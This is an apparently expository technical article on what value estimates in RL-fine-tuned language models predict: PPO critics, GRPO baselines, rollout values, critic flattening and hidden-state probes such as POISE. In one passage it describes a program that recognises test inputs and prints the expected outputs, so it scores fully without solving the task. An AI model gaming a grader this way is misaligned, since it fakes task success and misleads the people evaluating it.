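# What value estimates inside fine-tuned language models represent about expected reward

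## Reward, value and how they are measured

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A value estimate is a forecast of a response's score, made before the response is complete.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) includes a competition problem that asks how many values n can take when both roots of x² − mx + n are prime numbers and m is below 20. The paper divides a solution into steps. Halfway through, the model has worked out that m is the sum of the two primes and n is their product. It has listed the primes below 20 and must now write out every pair whose sum is below 20. There are 18 such pairs, so a program will return 1 if the model's final number is 18 and 0 otherwise. The answer has not been scored yet, but the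 work so far already affects the likely result. For example, a model that left 13 off its list of primes is less likely to score 1 than a model with the full list. The model, or a second network that trains beside it, may contain a forecast of the score. If so, researchers still have to find out exactly what the forecast is about.

### From reward to value

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. The grader may be a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences to score any response. It may also be a program, as in the primes problem, in which case the reward is called verifiable. Different graders use different scales. Sample output in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation shows reward-model scores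 of 3.92 and 6.84 for two summaries of forum posts, and these can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores from the same reward model.

Kazemnejad and colleagues use the standard formal description. The state s is the prompt plus every token so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the only effect of an action is to append that token. The reward is zero at every token except the last. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most reinforcement learning shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor below 1, but Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that language-model training sets the factor to 1: the reward judges the response as a whole, and there is no principled reason to count early tokens for less. The return from every state in a response then equals the one final reward R, and the value of a state is

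V(s) = E[R | s],

the average reward over all the ways the current policy might finish from s. With a reward of 1 or 0 this is simply the probability of success. If the policy would reach 18 in 60 of every 100 continuations, the value is 0.6.

Value depends on the current policy, so the same half-finished text has a higher value for a stronger model, and its value drifts during training even if the text stays the same. Before the first token of the response, the state is only the prompt, and V measures how hard the problem is for this model. Later, V also depends on what the model has written. Researchers use "value" for both. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) defines it for the prompt alone, whereas *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines it for any partial chain of reasoning. Evidence that an estimate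 reflects prompt difficulty does not establish that it also follows the reasoning.

A further complication is that many training runs charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The charge rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the usual form as a reward at each token:

r_t = score − β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)].

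Here π is the token's probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from that copy. The score is normally added only at the last token, while the penalty applies to every token. The Hugging Face software logs the raw score and the score minus the penalty separately, and its documentation describes the latter as the ultimate objective of training.

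The critic, the network that learns to predict value in such a run, therefore predicts the return after the KL deductions, as Lambert notes. This is the expected score minus the expected penalty on the tokens still to come, excluding penalties on tokens already written. If β is 0.05 and the expected total log-ratio over the remaining tokens is 10, the target is 0.5 below the expected score. On a 0-to-1 reward, an answer certain to succeed would then have a target of 0.5, the same as an answer with a 50% chance of success and no expected penalty. Two half-finished answers with the same chance of success can have different targets if one is likely to have a longer or more unusual ending.

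A critic's output is a forecast of the score alone only if the KL penalty is kept out of the reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the penalty in the policy's loss instead, so their critic predicted only correctness. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs now omit the penalty. Other deductions from the reward also change what the critic predicts. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end-of-text marker, and a critic trained this way must also predict whether the response will be cut off.

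### Prediction errors

Value moves as the text grows. The prediction error, or temporal-difference (TD) error, records each move:

δ = r + V(new state) − V(old state),

which is the reward just received plus the new estimate, minus the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primes problem stands at V = 0.6 once the model has its list of primes. The model then writes out the pairs that begin with 2 and leaves out (2, 17). It could still catch the slip, but it rarely would, so the value falls to 0.1. No reward has arrived, and the error is 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The model carries on, answers 17 and receives 0. Nothing remains to earn after the end, so the new value is 0 and the last error is 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

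The two errors sum to −0.6. For any response, the sum equals R − V(start), because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. If the model had caught the slip and answered 18, the errors would have been −0.5 and +0.9, which sum to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The individual errors show where the value estimate changed. In the failed answer, −0.5 of the −0.6 comes from the line where the model lost the pair.

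When values are exact, the errors from any state average to zero. At V = 0.1, for example, the error is +0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 nine times in ten. If the average error over many samples stays above or below zero, the estimate is wrong.

The formula applies to tokens, reasoning steps or paragraphs. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step changed the chance of success on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps hardly changed it. Neuroscientists use the same quantity to describe the firing of dopamine cells, and some of this field's vocabulary comes from neuroscience.

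### Why PPO has a critic and GRPO does not

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes as its standard case the training recipe of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO uses value estimates to make its updates less noisy. The simplest policy update makes the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. This is correct on average but very noisy, since a success on a trivial problem counts as much as a success on a difficult one. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward that was expected anyway, reduces the noise without changing the average update. The value is close to the best possible baseline. A token's advantage is the difference between what it led to and what was expected before it. Because an action only appends a token, the advantage equals the prediction error at that token.

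PPO takes its values from a critic that trains alongside the policy. Engineers often start the critic as a copy of the initial policy or of the reward model, and swap the layer that scores next tokens for one that puts out a single number. At each token the critic's loss is the squared gap between its prediction and the return that followed,

½ (V̂(s_t) − G_t)²,

where V̂ is the critic's estimate and G_t the return from that point. The prediction with the smallest squared error over many samples is their mean, so this loss pulls the critic towards the average reward and gives it no reason to record the spread. PPO implementations then usually blend the prediction errors of later tokens into each advantage, with a weight λ that sets how far ahead the blend reaches. Kazemnejad and colleagues found λ = 1 best for mathematics. At that setting the intermediate values cancel as in the worked example,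 and the advantage is just R − V̂(s_t).

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, Kazemnejad and colleagues count 112 GB of GPU memory for the critic and its optimiser, and Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training. *DeepSeekMath* also points out the difficulty of training a critic to be accurate at every token when the grader usually scores only the last one.

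*DeepSeekMath* addressed both problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 5 of 8 answers to the primes problem are right, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Every token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.77, and every token in a wrong one gets −1.29. The line that omits (2, 17) gets the same −1.29 as the correct lines above it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a family of methods that replace the critic with sampled rewards. Two related methods are RLOO, which leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline, and ReMax, which subtracts the reward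 of a single response in which the policy always takes its most probable token.

The group mean in GRPO is also a value estimate, but only for the prompt. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of a partial answer, and it doesn't train a network to predict the group means. Researchers therefore have to look in the policy itself for any estimate of how a partial answer will score.

Nothing guarantees that it is there. Xu and colleagues offer a reason to expect it, which they present as intuition and not as proof. In an idealised setting, where a policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the best policy satisfies

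log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ,

where Q(s, a) is the value after taking action a, and τ sets the size of the bonus. A capable policy, on this view, already encodes something about value. The formula supports less than that. It ties the token probabilities to the difference between Q and V, and adding 0.3 to both changes no probability at all. A policy could rank its next tokens perfectly and hold no record of whether the answer as a whole is going well. The matter has to be settled by looking.

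Some recent methods also use a critic, or learned value model, again. GRPO and its variants are still among the most widely used methods for verifiable rewards, according to Choi and colleagues, but a group of responses cannot be used for training until the slowest one finishes, which causes serious delays when the model is an agent taking many actions. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the groups, trains on each response as it arrives, and uses a critic to reduce noise. *Li²SAO* (2026) starts with groups and switches permanently to single responses once its critic reliably separates good outcomes from bad. Current models are therefore trained both with and without critics, and some have a trained critic that can be compared with any value estimates inside the policy.

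### Measuring value from outside and from inside

To judge an estimate, researchers need something to compare it with, and one finished response yields only a single 1 or 0. Text has a convenient property, though. Anyone can feed a partial answer back to the model and let it continue again, whereas most environments in reinforcement learning cannot return to an arbitrary midpoint. Sampling K continuations from a state and averaging their rewards gives the rollout value. It is unbiased, and with a 1-or-0 reward its standard error is

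√(V(1 − V) / K).

The standard error is largest at a true value of 0.5, where it is about 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.03 with 256. Halving it takes four times as many continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 9 continuations per state during training and 256 for the reference values they checked critics against. The sampling settings count as part of the policy, so a rollout value measured at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) may not hold at another.

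These errors limit how precisely rollouts can test a value estimate. Choi and colleagues check their estimates against averages of 8 rollouts. For a prompt with a true value of 0.5, even an exact estimate would differ from such an average by 0.14 on average, so part of any reported error comes from the rollouts. Prediction errors are noisier still, because each is the difference between two noisy numbers. If two successive steps both have a true value of 0.5 and each gets 8 continuations, their rollout values will differ by more than 0.3 about one time in five by chance. A sharp drop at one step of one answer is therefore weak evidence unless it is measured with many continuations.

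The policy does not output any value estimate it forms internally, so researchers look for one in the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position. A value probe is a small predictor trained to predict the reward or the rollout value from a hidden state. Choi and colleagues use linear regression, and Xu and colleagues use a two-layer network.

A probe's performance is often measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked success gets a higher reading than a randomly picked failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the order of the readings, a probe that reads 0.51 for every success and 0.50 for every failure scores 1, even though its readings are poor estimates of the probability of success.

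An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the model uses it. Ablation tests this by setting chosen activations to zero and observing how behaviour changes. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states, for example the direction that a probe associates with high value. Both can mislead if the change also damages something unrelated, so a careful experiment repeats the intervention on other activations or with other vectors for comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state as a small number of active features, many of which a person can interpret by reading the texts that activate them.

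### What an estimate may be predicting

If a critic or a probe outputs 0.9 halfway through an answer, that value may predict the score the grader will give, or it may track whether the response will do the intended task. It may instead reflect how confident the model is in the answer it is heading toward, regardless of what the grader or the task requires.

On the primes problem these are nearly the same, because the checker is reliable and a well-calibrated model is confident mostly when it is right. They can differ on other tasks. If the model writes "eighteen" and the checker accepts only digits, the model has solved the problem but scores 0. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs gets a full score without solving the task. And a model that has missed (2, 17) and never rechecks its work may answer 17 with complete confidence in every continuation, in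 which case the value is zero because every continuation is wrong.

The mean of the grader's scores over a batch of continuations gives the expected score. Checking the same continuations independently of the grader gives the rate of real success, and the share of them that agree on a single final answer gives one measure of confidence.

The literature does not always separate confidence from correctness. Xu and colleagues describe their value readings as predictors of the model's confidence but evaluate them by whether the answer was correct. Across four models and two benchmarks, the readings reached an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the confidence the model stated when prompted and 0.48 for the probability of its next token. The readings therefore do not merely reproduce stated confidence. These benchmarks cannot show whether the readings track correctness or the checker's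 verdict, because the two almost always agree. Distinguishing them requires a grader with a known fault, such as a reward model that gives long answers too much credit, and readings from responses where that fault determines the score.

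## What trained critics predict and where they fail

A PPO critic is the most explicit value estimate in language-model training, since its only output is a forecast of the return. Since 2024, several groups have compared that forecast directly with rollout values. Trained critics predict fairly well which prompts and responses will earn a reward, but are much worse at predicting how the chance of success changes from one step of a response to the next.

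### One target for every prefix

As Lambert describes, PPO trains the critic and the policy on the same responses, with separate losses. If the only reward comes at the end, with no KL penalty and λ = 1, the critic's target is the same at every token. For example, the answer to the primes problem that left out the pair (2, 17) scored 0, so the target is 0 both at the correct list of primes, where the true value was 0.6, and after the omission, where it was 0.1.

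These targets are right on average, because 60% of the responses that continue from the correct list would give a target of 1. But ordinary PPO repeats only the prompt, and never samples many continuations of the same half-finished answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question over a training run, so the critic gets 64 outcomes for the state before the first token and usually one for a state deep inside a response. Its predictions for later states have to generalise from other texts.

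A critic can do well on the usual measures by learning only how often the policy solves each prompt. Suppose the policy solves half of its prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that ignores the response and outputs 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the prompt has a mean squared error of 0.0475, while the variance of the rewards is 0.25. Engineers often judge critics by explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, which is 0.81 here.

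Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show how the loss itself favours flat predictions. If v_t is the prediction at token t, v̄ the mean prediction over the response and T the number of tokens, then

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

The first term on the right depends only on the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any rise or fall adds to it. With unlimited data, the true values still minimise the loss, because predictions that rise in successful responses and fall in failed ones reduce the first term by more than they add to the second. With limited data, however, any variation in the predictions increases the second term immediately but reduces the first only once the critic has learned which steps matter.

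### VinePPO's comparison with rollouts

VinePPO (2024) is an early test of critics against rollout values. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step of DeepSeekMath 7B's answers to MATH problems and treated the average reward as the true value. They had tuned PPO extensively, and their critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which they took as a sign of good training.

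The predictions were nevertheless biased. The critic often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the rollout value. The critic's accuracy began low and rose to about 65% during training. VinePPO replaces the critic with averages of fresh continuations, which were 70% to 90% accurate. Even an exact critic would score below 100% because the rollout values are noisy. At a true value of 0.5, the average of 256 rollouts would be off by more than 0.05 about one time in nine.

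The VinePPO paper also tested whether the critic could rank alternative next steps. It sampled five steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest rollout value. A random guess is right one time in five, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training, improving only slightly. VinePPO's own estimates picked the best step with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough for a better estimator to tell them apart.

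The critic's error also grew over the course of the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic relies on memory, so it does well on early steps, which resemble its training text, but fails to generalise to later steps, which are more varied. A simpler possibility is that the critic had learned only the difficulty of each prompt, which would produce the same growing error without memorising any steps. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, a critic that always outputs 0.5 is exactly right at the start. Near the end, the answer is usually bound to succeed or fail, so the same output is wrong by almost 0.5.

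### Two biases in long responses

PPO can also fail because the critic is poorly initialized or learns from poor targets. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. They initialized the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95, both common choices at the time. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The grading program checked only the final answer and gave no bonus for short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

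The first problem came from using a copy of the reward model as the critic. A reward model learns to score finished responses at the end-of-text marker, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A critic should forecast how the response will turn out. When the copy serves as the critic, its output rises as the response becomes more complete, and each rise produces a positive prediction error even if the chance of success has not improved. A token's advantage adds up the errors that follow it, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in the measured advantages and attribute the shrinking responses to it.

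The other bias comes from λ. When λ is below 1, the critic's target mixes the final reward with the critic's own later predictions, and the weight on the reward shrinks by a factor of λ with each token of distance. *VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance training recipe, gives the example of λ = 0.95, where the weight falls to about 0.006 over 100 tokens. In a response of several thousand tokens, the critic therefore learns its early predictions almost entirely from its later ones. Information about the reward can reach the early predictions only through the later ones, over many updates, and the later predictions also pass back any bias they have.

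Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each bias. Before the main run, they freeze the policy and train the critic on its responses with λ = 1, so that the critic starts the run already able to make forecasts for that policy. During the run, they keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets but use a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Adding only critic pretraining raised the score to 29.4%, and adding both remedies raised it to 41.9%. GRPO scored 35.8%. With a 16,000-token limit, PPO with both remedies scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

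In one comparison, AIME scores rose and then fell as critic pretraining got longer. After 100 steps of policy training, critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic pretrained for 150 steps had overfit.

*VAPO* builds on both remedies and also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of each response. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from about 5 with plain PPO to 60.4. These results show that the critic's starting point and targets can determine whether PPO works at all on long answers. However, the scores measure the policy's performance, and a critic can stop damaging training without learning to track individual steps.

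### Prompt-level and step-level accuracy

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate these two abilities in *Hista and Numca*. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. They compared the critic with GRPO's group average, here taken from 40 responses. The mean absolute error was 0.164 for the group average, 0.161 for the critic on problems it had not seen, and 0.152 for the critic on data it had trained on. Most of the critic's predictions were close to the group average.

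Chen and colleagues estimated each reference value from only 20 continuations, so rollout noise contributes up to about 0.09 to each of these errors. This noise affects all the methods alike and does not explain why the critic gained so little from reading the partial answer. The critic did only slightly better on familiar data, which suggests that memorising steps contributed little, at least for this small model.

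Li and colleagues followed a critic through a full PPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base and estimated the value at each measured point from 128 to 256 continuations. These rollout values often jumped or dropped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved, a pattern they call value flattening. As training went on, the critic's mean prediction for a response got better at separating correct responses from wrong ones. But the critic got worse at tracking changes within a response, and a smaller share of the variation in its predictions came from within responses.

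They also found flattening outside language, in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. With the training settings fixed, the critic's value estimates became smoother across the grid and less accurate as the grid grew. A larger grid also leaves less training data per square, so this experiment cannot distinguish a general tendency to flatten from undertraining.

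*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) reports several tests of the same critics, using 256 continuations per state. Near the end of a response, PPO's critic valued partial answers from successful responses above those from failed ones 78% of the time. If the pairs come from different prompts, the critic's estimate of prompt difficulty would account for part of that figure. In a stricter test, the critic had to pick the partial answer with the highest rollout value from those for the same prompt at the same stage. It scored about 15%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For analysis and calculation steps, which made up about 90% of all steps, the correlation between step-to-step changes in the critic's value and in the rollout value was near zero.

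One explanation is that an ordinary critic, which reads the partial answer once and outputs a number, can't do enough computation to forecast success. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, cite results from complexity theory that some value functions need more sequential computation than a fixed-depth transformer is believed to be able to do in a single pass. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. They propose instead a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, which predicted values more accurately.

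The theory concerns specially constructed problems and does not show that competition mathematics is among them. But the primes problem illustrates why a critic might need to do some computation. To detect that the value has dropped, it must determine that 2 + 17 is less than 20 and that the pair is missing from the list.

Liang and colleagues make that work easier by also giving their critic two other responses to the same prompt, labelled right or wrong, and the correct answer if all the other responses failed. This raised the 78% to about 94%, the 15% to about 50%, and the near-zero correlation to about 0.2. With the extra text, a critic of 0.6 billion parameters reached an explained variance of 0.655, compared with 0.446 for an ordinary critic of 4 billion.

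Liang and colleagues describe the extra text as information that the partial answer lacks, but it doesn't change the true value. The policy writes each response independently, so once the prompt and the partial answer are fixed, the other responses add no information about how this one will end. They help because the critic can compare the partial answer with finished responses instead of solving the problem itself.

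Li and colleagues instead trained the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of long responses. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and produce nearly the same update, so a response with thousands of tokens provides far fewer distinct updates than tokens. The critic's squared error, measured after subtracting each response's mean, fell by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third.

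The variance term in the loss cannot fully explain this improvement. Three randomly placed points also limit that term to three predictions, but the policy trained with them scored 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% of ordinary PPO. The policy trained with evenly spaced points scored 45.6%.

### Whether critics get the direction right

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the critic's prediction moves in the right direction, which is simpler than testing the size of the change. The study used 64 prompts, with eight responses to each, at five stages of training Qwen3-8B-Base. It measured rollout values at nine points in every response, using 128 continuations per point, and compared the sign of each change with the sign of the critic's change.

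PPO's critic agreed with the rollouts 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy went from a correct statement about sin² x to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The critic's prediction rose by 0.036 even though the rollout value fell by 0.992.

Some of the measured changes are no larger than the rollout noise, and any critic would agree with those only about half the time. This noise pulls scores towards 50% but cannot push them below it. A score of 45.91% could come from a critic whose output drifts slightly downward along every response, regardless of the text, because that critic would be wrong whenever the true value rises. The score therefore doesn't prove that the critic rates good steps as bad and bad steps as good.

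Wang and colleagues designed a different critic around an identity for how values change. Under a fixed policy with a reward of 1 or 0, each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed, and Bayes' rule gives the new value. The rule takes its simplest form in log-odds, where logit V = log [V / (1 − V)]:

logit V(new) − logit V(old) = log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)].

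The two probabilities on the right are how often the policy writes this token at this point in responses that succeed and in responses that fail. Suppose the value is 0.6 and the next token is four times as likely in failing responses as in successful ones. The token divides the odds of success by 4, from 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 0.375, so the new value is 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.27. If the value were 0.9, the same token would lower it only to about 0.69. Both changes are −1.39 in log-odds.

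By the same calculation, the line that left out (2, 17) and lowered the value from 0.6 to 0.1 must be 13.5 times as likely to appear in failing answers as in successful ones.

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds its critic on this sum. At each token the network outputs a change, the critic adds it to the changes from all earlier tokens, and a sigmoid function converts the total to a probability. The training target is still the final reward at every position, but the loss is cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting probabilities, instead of squared error. Training provides no correct value for an individual change. Each change affects all later predictions, so its training signal combines their errors.

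The identity does not make the critic's changes accurate, because any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1, right or wrong, can be written as such a running sum. The new form changes what is easy for the network to learn, and whether that helps is an empirical question.

To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same fixed policy. An ordinary critic trained with squared error got the sign of the change right 50.5% of the time, and one trained with cross-entropy 50.7%. The cumulative critic did slightly better than chance, at 52.7% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 53.8%). When they kept only changes larger than one standard error of the rollout noise, the scores were 51.2%, 51.1% and 53.9%, respectively.

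During full training, the cumulative critic's lead over PPO's critic grew to between 4 and 7 points, largely because PPO's critic got worse. At the last stage, the cumulative critic was still right only about 52% or 53% of the time.

The policies improved much more. With eight responses per prompt, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With a single response per prompt, Qwen3-4B rose from 54.0% to 64.1%. A 9-billion-parameter model gained 7 points on average on coding tests.

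### Why policies improve with poor critics

PPO can train a good policy with a poor critic because at λ = 1 the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, which does not change the average update. For any prediction b(s) that does not depend on the next token a,

E[∇ log π(a | s) · b(s)] = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so an equal push on all of them changes nothing on average.

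In the failed primes answer, a critic that always predicts 0.6 gives every token an advantage of −0.6, while an exact critic gives −0.1 to the tokens after the omission. The flat critic therefore penalizes those later tokens too heavily in this response. The excess cancels out over many responses, but it makes the update noisier.

GRPO's group average is constant within each response by design, so an ordinary critic that has learned little beyond prompt difficulty should train policies about as well as GRPO, and it does. Li and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller and a larger model, and in all six comparisons the average mathematics scores were within 2 points of each other. Choi and colleagues used a baseline read from the policy's own hidden states and got better overall results than PPO.

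Li and colleagues point out that this protection covers only the average update at the policy that generated the responses, while PPO uses finite batches, often reuses them for several updates and clips large changes. When λ is below 1, later predictions replace part of the reward, so errors in those predictions can also bias the average update.

Several repairs that brought critics' estimates closer to rollout values also improved the policy. The table shows three of them. Each pair of policy scores gives ordinary PPO first, then the repaired version. The benchmarks differ between rows.

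| Repair | Change in critic accuracy | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer training positions (Li and colleagues) | Squared error within responses 11% to 36% lower | 37.6% → 45.6% | 48.5% → 50.5% |
| Other responses as context (Liang and colleagues) | Correlation with step changes from about 0 to about 0.2 | 43.5% → 50.3% | 47.9% → 51.6% |
| Cumulative critic (Wang and colleagues) | Correct signs from 50.7% to 52.7% with a fixed policy | 34.6% → 41.6% | 37.5% → 45.9% |

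The evidence that TPPO's policy gains come from better tracking of steps is weak. Wang and colleagues found that replacing squared error with cross-entropy in an ordinary critic also improved the policy, though by less than TPPO did. In the fixed-policy test, the same replacement left the accuracy of the signs almost unchanged, at 50.7% against 50.5%. At least part of the policy improvement can therefore come from something other than better tracking.

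The range of the predictions is a likely explanation. A critic trained with squared error can predict 1.1 for a correct answer whose reward is 1, which makes the advantage −0.1 and pushes the policy away from correct tokens. The sigmoid in the cross-entropy and cumulative critics prevents this by keeping predictions from exceeding 1.

The same effect complicates another TPPO result. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of the advantage matched the rollout-based sign 15 to 20 points more often with TPPO than with PPO over the last four stages. With a reward of 1 or 0, any critic that stays between 0 and 1 gives correct responses a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one, however badly it tracks the steps. Mismatches arise only when a prediction leaves that range, or when all continuations from a point earn the same reward as the original response, which makes the rollout-based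 advantage exactly zero.

VinePPO provides better evidence that accurate step values help. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings and replaced only the critic's predictions with rollout averages. Accuracy rose above PPO's, and on a 1.1-billion-parameter model it rose further as they increased the number of continuations per state from one to three and then nine. Each VinePPO training step was slower, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on that model and about two-thirds of the time on the 7-billion-parameter one. A critic that matched the rollout averages without the extra sampling would be valuable, but the repaired critics in the table are still far less accurate on individual steps.

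## Reading expected reward from the policy's hidden states

A critic mostly learns how hard each prompt is, and the policy already computes hidden states from the same prompt. Several groups have therefore replaced the critic with a small probe, often a linear regression, fitted to those states. These probes predict success well. It is harder to tell what information they use, because hidden states also encode the question's length, topic and wording, each of which helps to predict success.

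### Why a policy might hold a forecast

Xu and colleagues' reason for expecting a value estimate inside the policy is the idealised relation log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ, which can be extended from single tokens to whole responses. Adding a token leads to exactly one new state, so Q(s, a) equals V at that state, and after the last token V equals the reward R. Summing over all the tokens of a response y to a prompt x cancels the values in between:

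τ log π(y | x) = R(x, y) − V(x).

For two responses to the same prompt, V(x) also cancels. If τ is 0.5, a response that earns 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one that earns 0. The probabilities therefore rank responses to one prompt by reward but, like single-token probabilities, do not determine the prompt's value. V also includes the future randomness bonus, so it is not quite the expected reward, and real training stops well short of this optimum. Probes have most easily found the value of the prompt as a whole, which this relation does not predict.

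Forecasting reward could also help the policy. A model that can tell when an answer is going badly could recheck a line, try another method or write "I don't know", and training might reinforce the computation behind those choices. But the hidden states may hold only the inputs to a forecast, such as the topic and the size of the numbers. Because the probe is trained on outcomes, it could learn to combine those inputs into a prediction that the policy never makes.

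### How POISE builds a baseline from hidden states

Choi and colleagues put a probe to work inside training, in a method called POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation). They wanted an accurate baseline that does not need many responses to each prompt. If an update uses B responses in total, with m for each prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

Σ_w / B + m Σ_b / B,

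where Σ_w is the variation among responses to the same prompt and Σ_b the variation between prompts. For a fixed B, the second term grows with m. GRPO needs a large m to get an accurate group mean, so it pays for a good baseline with noisier updates. POISE uses two responses per prompt.

The probe takes one prompt and one finished response at a time. On Qwen3-4B, its input is 5,123 numbers. The mean layer-19 hidden states of the last ten prompt tokens and the last ten reasoning tokens supply 2,560 numbers each. The other three are the average token entropy over the whole response, over the reasoning and over the answer. Token entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

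The target is the mean reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt:

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j,

where K is the number of responses and r_j the reward of response j. If 5 of 8 answers to the primes problem are right, the target is 4/7 for a right answer and 5/7 for a wrong one. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the probe from learning to grade the response it reads. It learns to predict how well the policy does on the prompt, and it uses the response only as evidence about that. During training there are just two responses, so each target is a single 1 or 0. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, averages out the noise over many recent prompts, and POISE refits it as the policy changes.

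Each response then gets its baseline from the other one. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the inputs from the two responses and g is the probe, the advantages are

A₁ = R₁ − g(φ₂) and A₂ = R₂ − g(φ₁).

A baseline is guaranteed to leave the average update unchanged only if it is independent of the response it applies to. If the probe used each response's own hidden states and could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it would output about 1 for right answers and about 0 for wrong ones. Every advantage would then be near zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing. POISE avoids this by computing each response's baseline from the hidden states of a second response, which the policy generates independently. When trained only on mathematics, POISE averaged 50.1% over seven benchmarks, while a version that used each response's own states averaged 40.7%. The base model averaged 25.8%.

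Choi and colleagues' main runs covered six domains, including code, logic and science. On Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, against 56.8% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used eight responses per prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE scored 49.9% and DAPO 48.0%. RLOO with two responses per prompt differs from POISE only in using the other response's actual reward as the baseline. It scored 1.7 and 1.6 points below POISE on the two models, so the probe's prediction was a better baseline than a single observed reward.

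### Comparing the probe with a critic

Choi and colleagues also tested the probe's predictions directly, on four policies of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. They compared the probe with a critic as large as the policy, trained on the same 4,096 examples, and scored both against the average reward over 8 rollouts. The probe had the smaller error in 16 of the 20 combinations of policy and dataset, and the higher correlation in 18. On Qwen3-4B, the correlation on one mathematics dataset was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic. On coding, it was 0.61 for the probe and 0.06 for the critic. For the smallest policy, the critic had the higher correlation on coding, at 0.71 compared with 0.58 for the probe.

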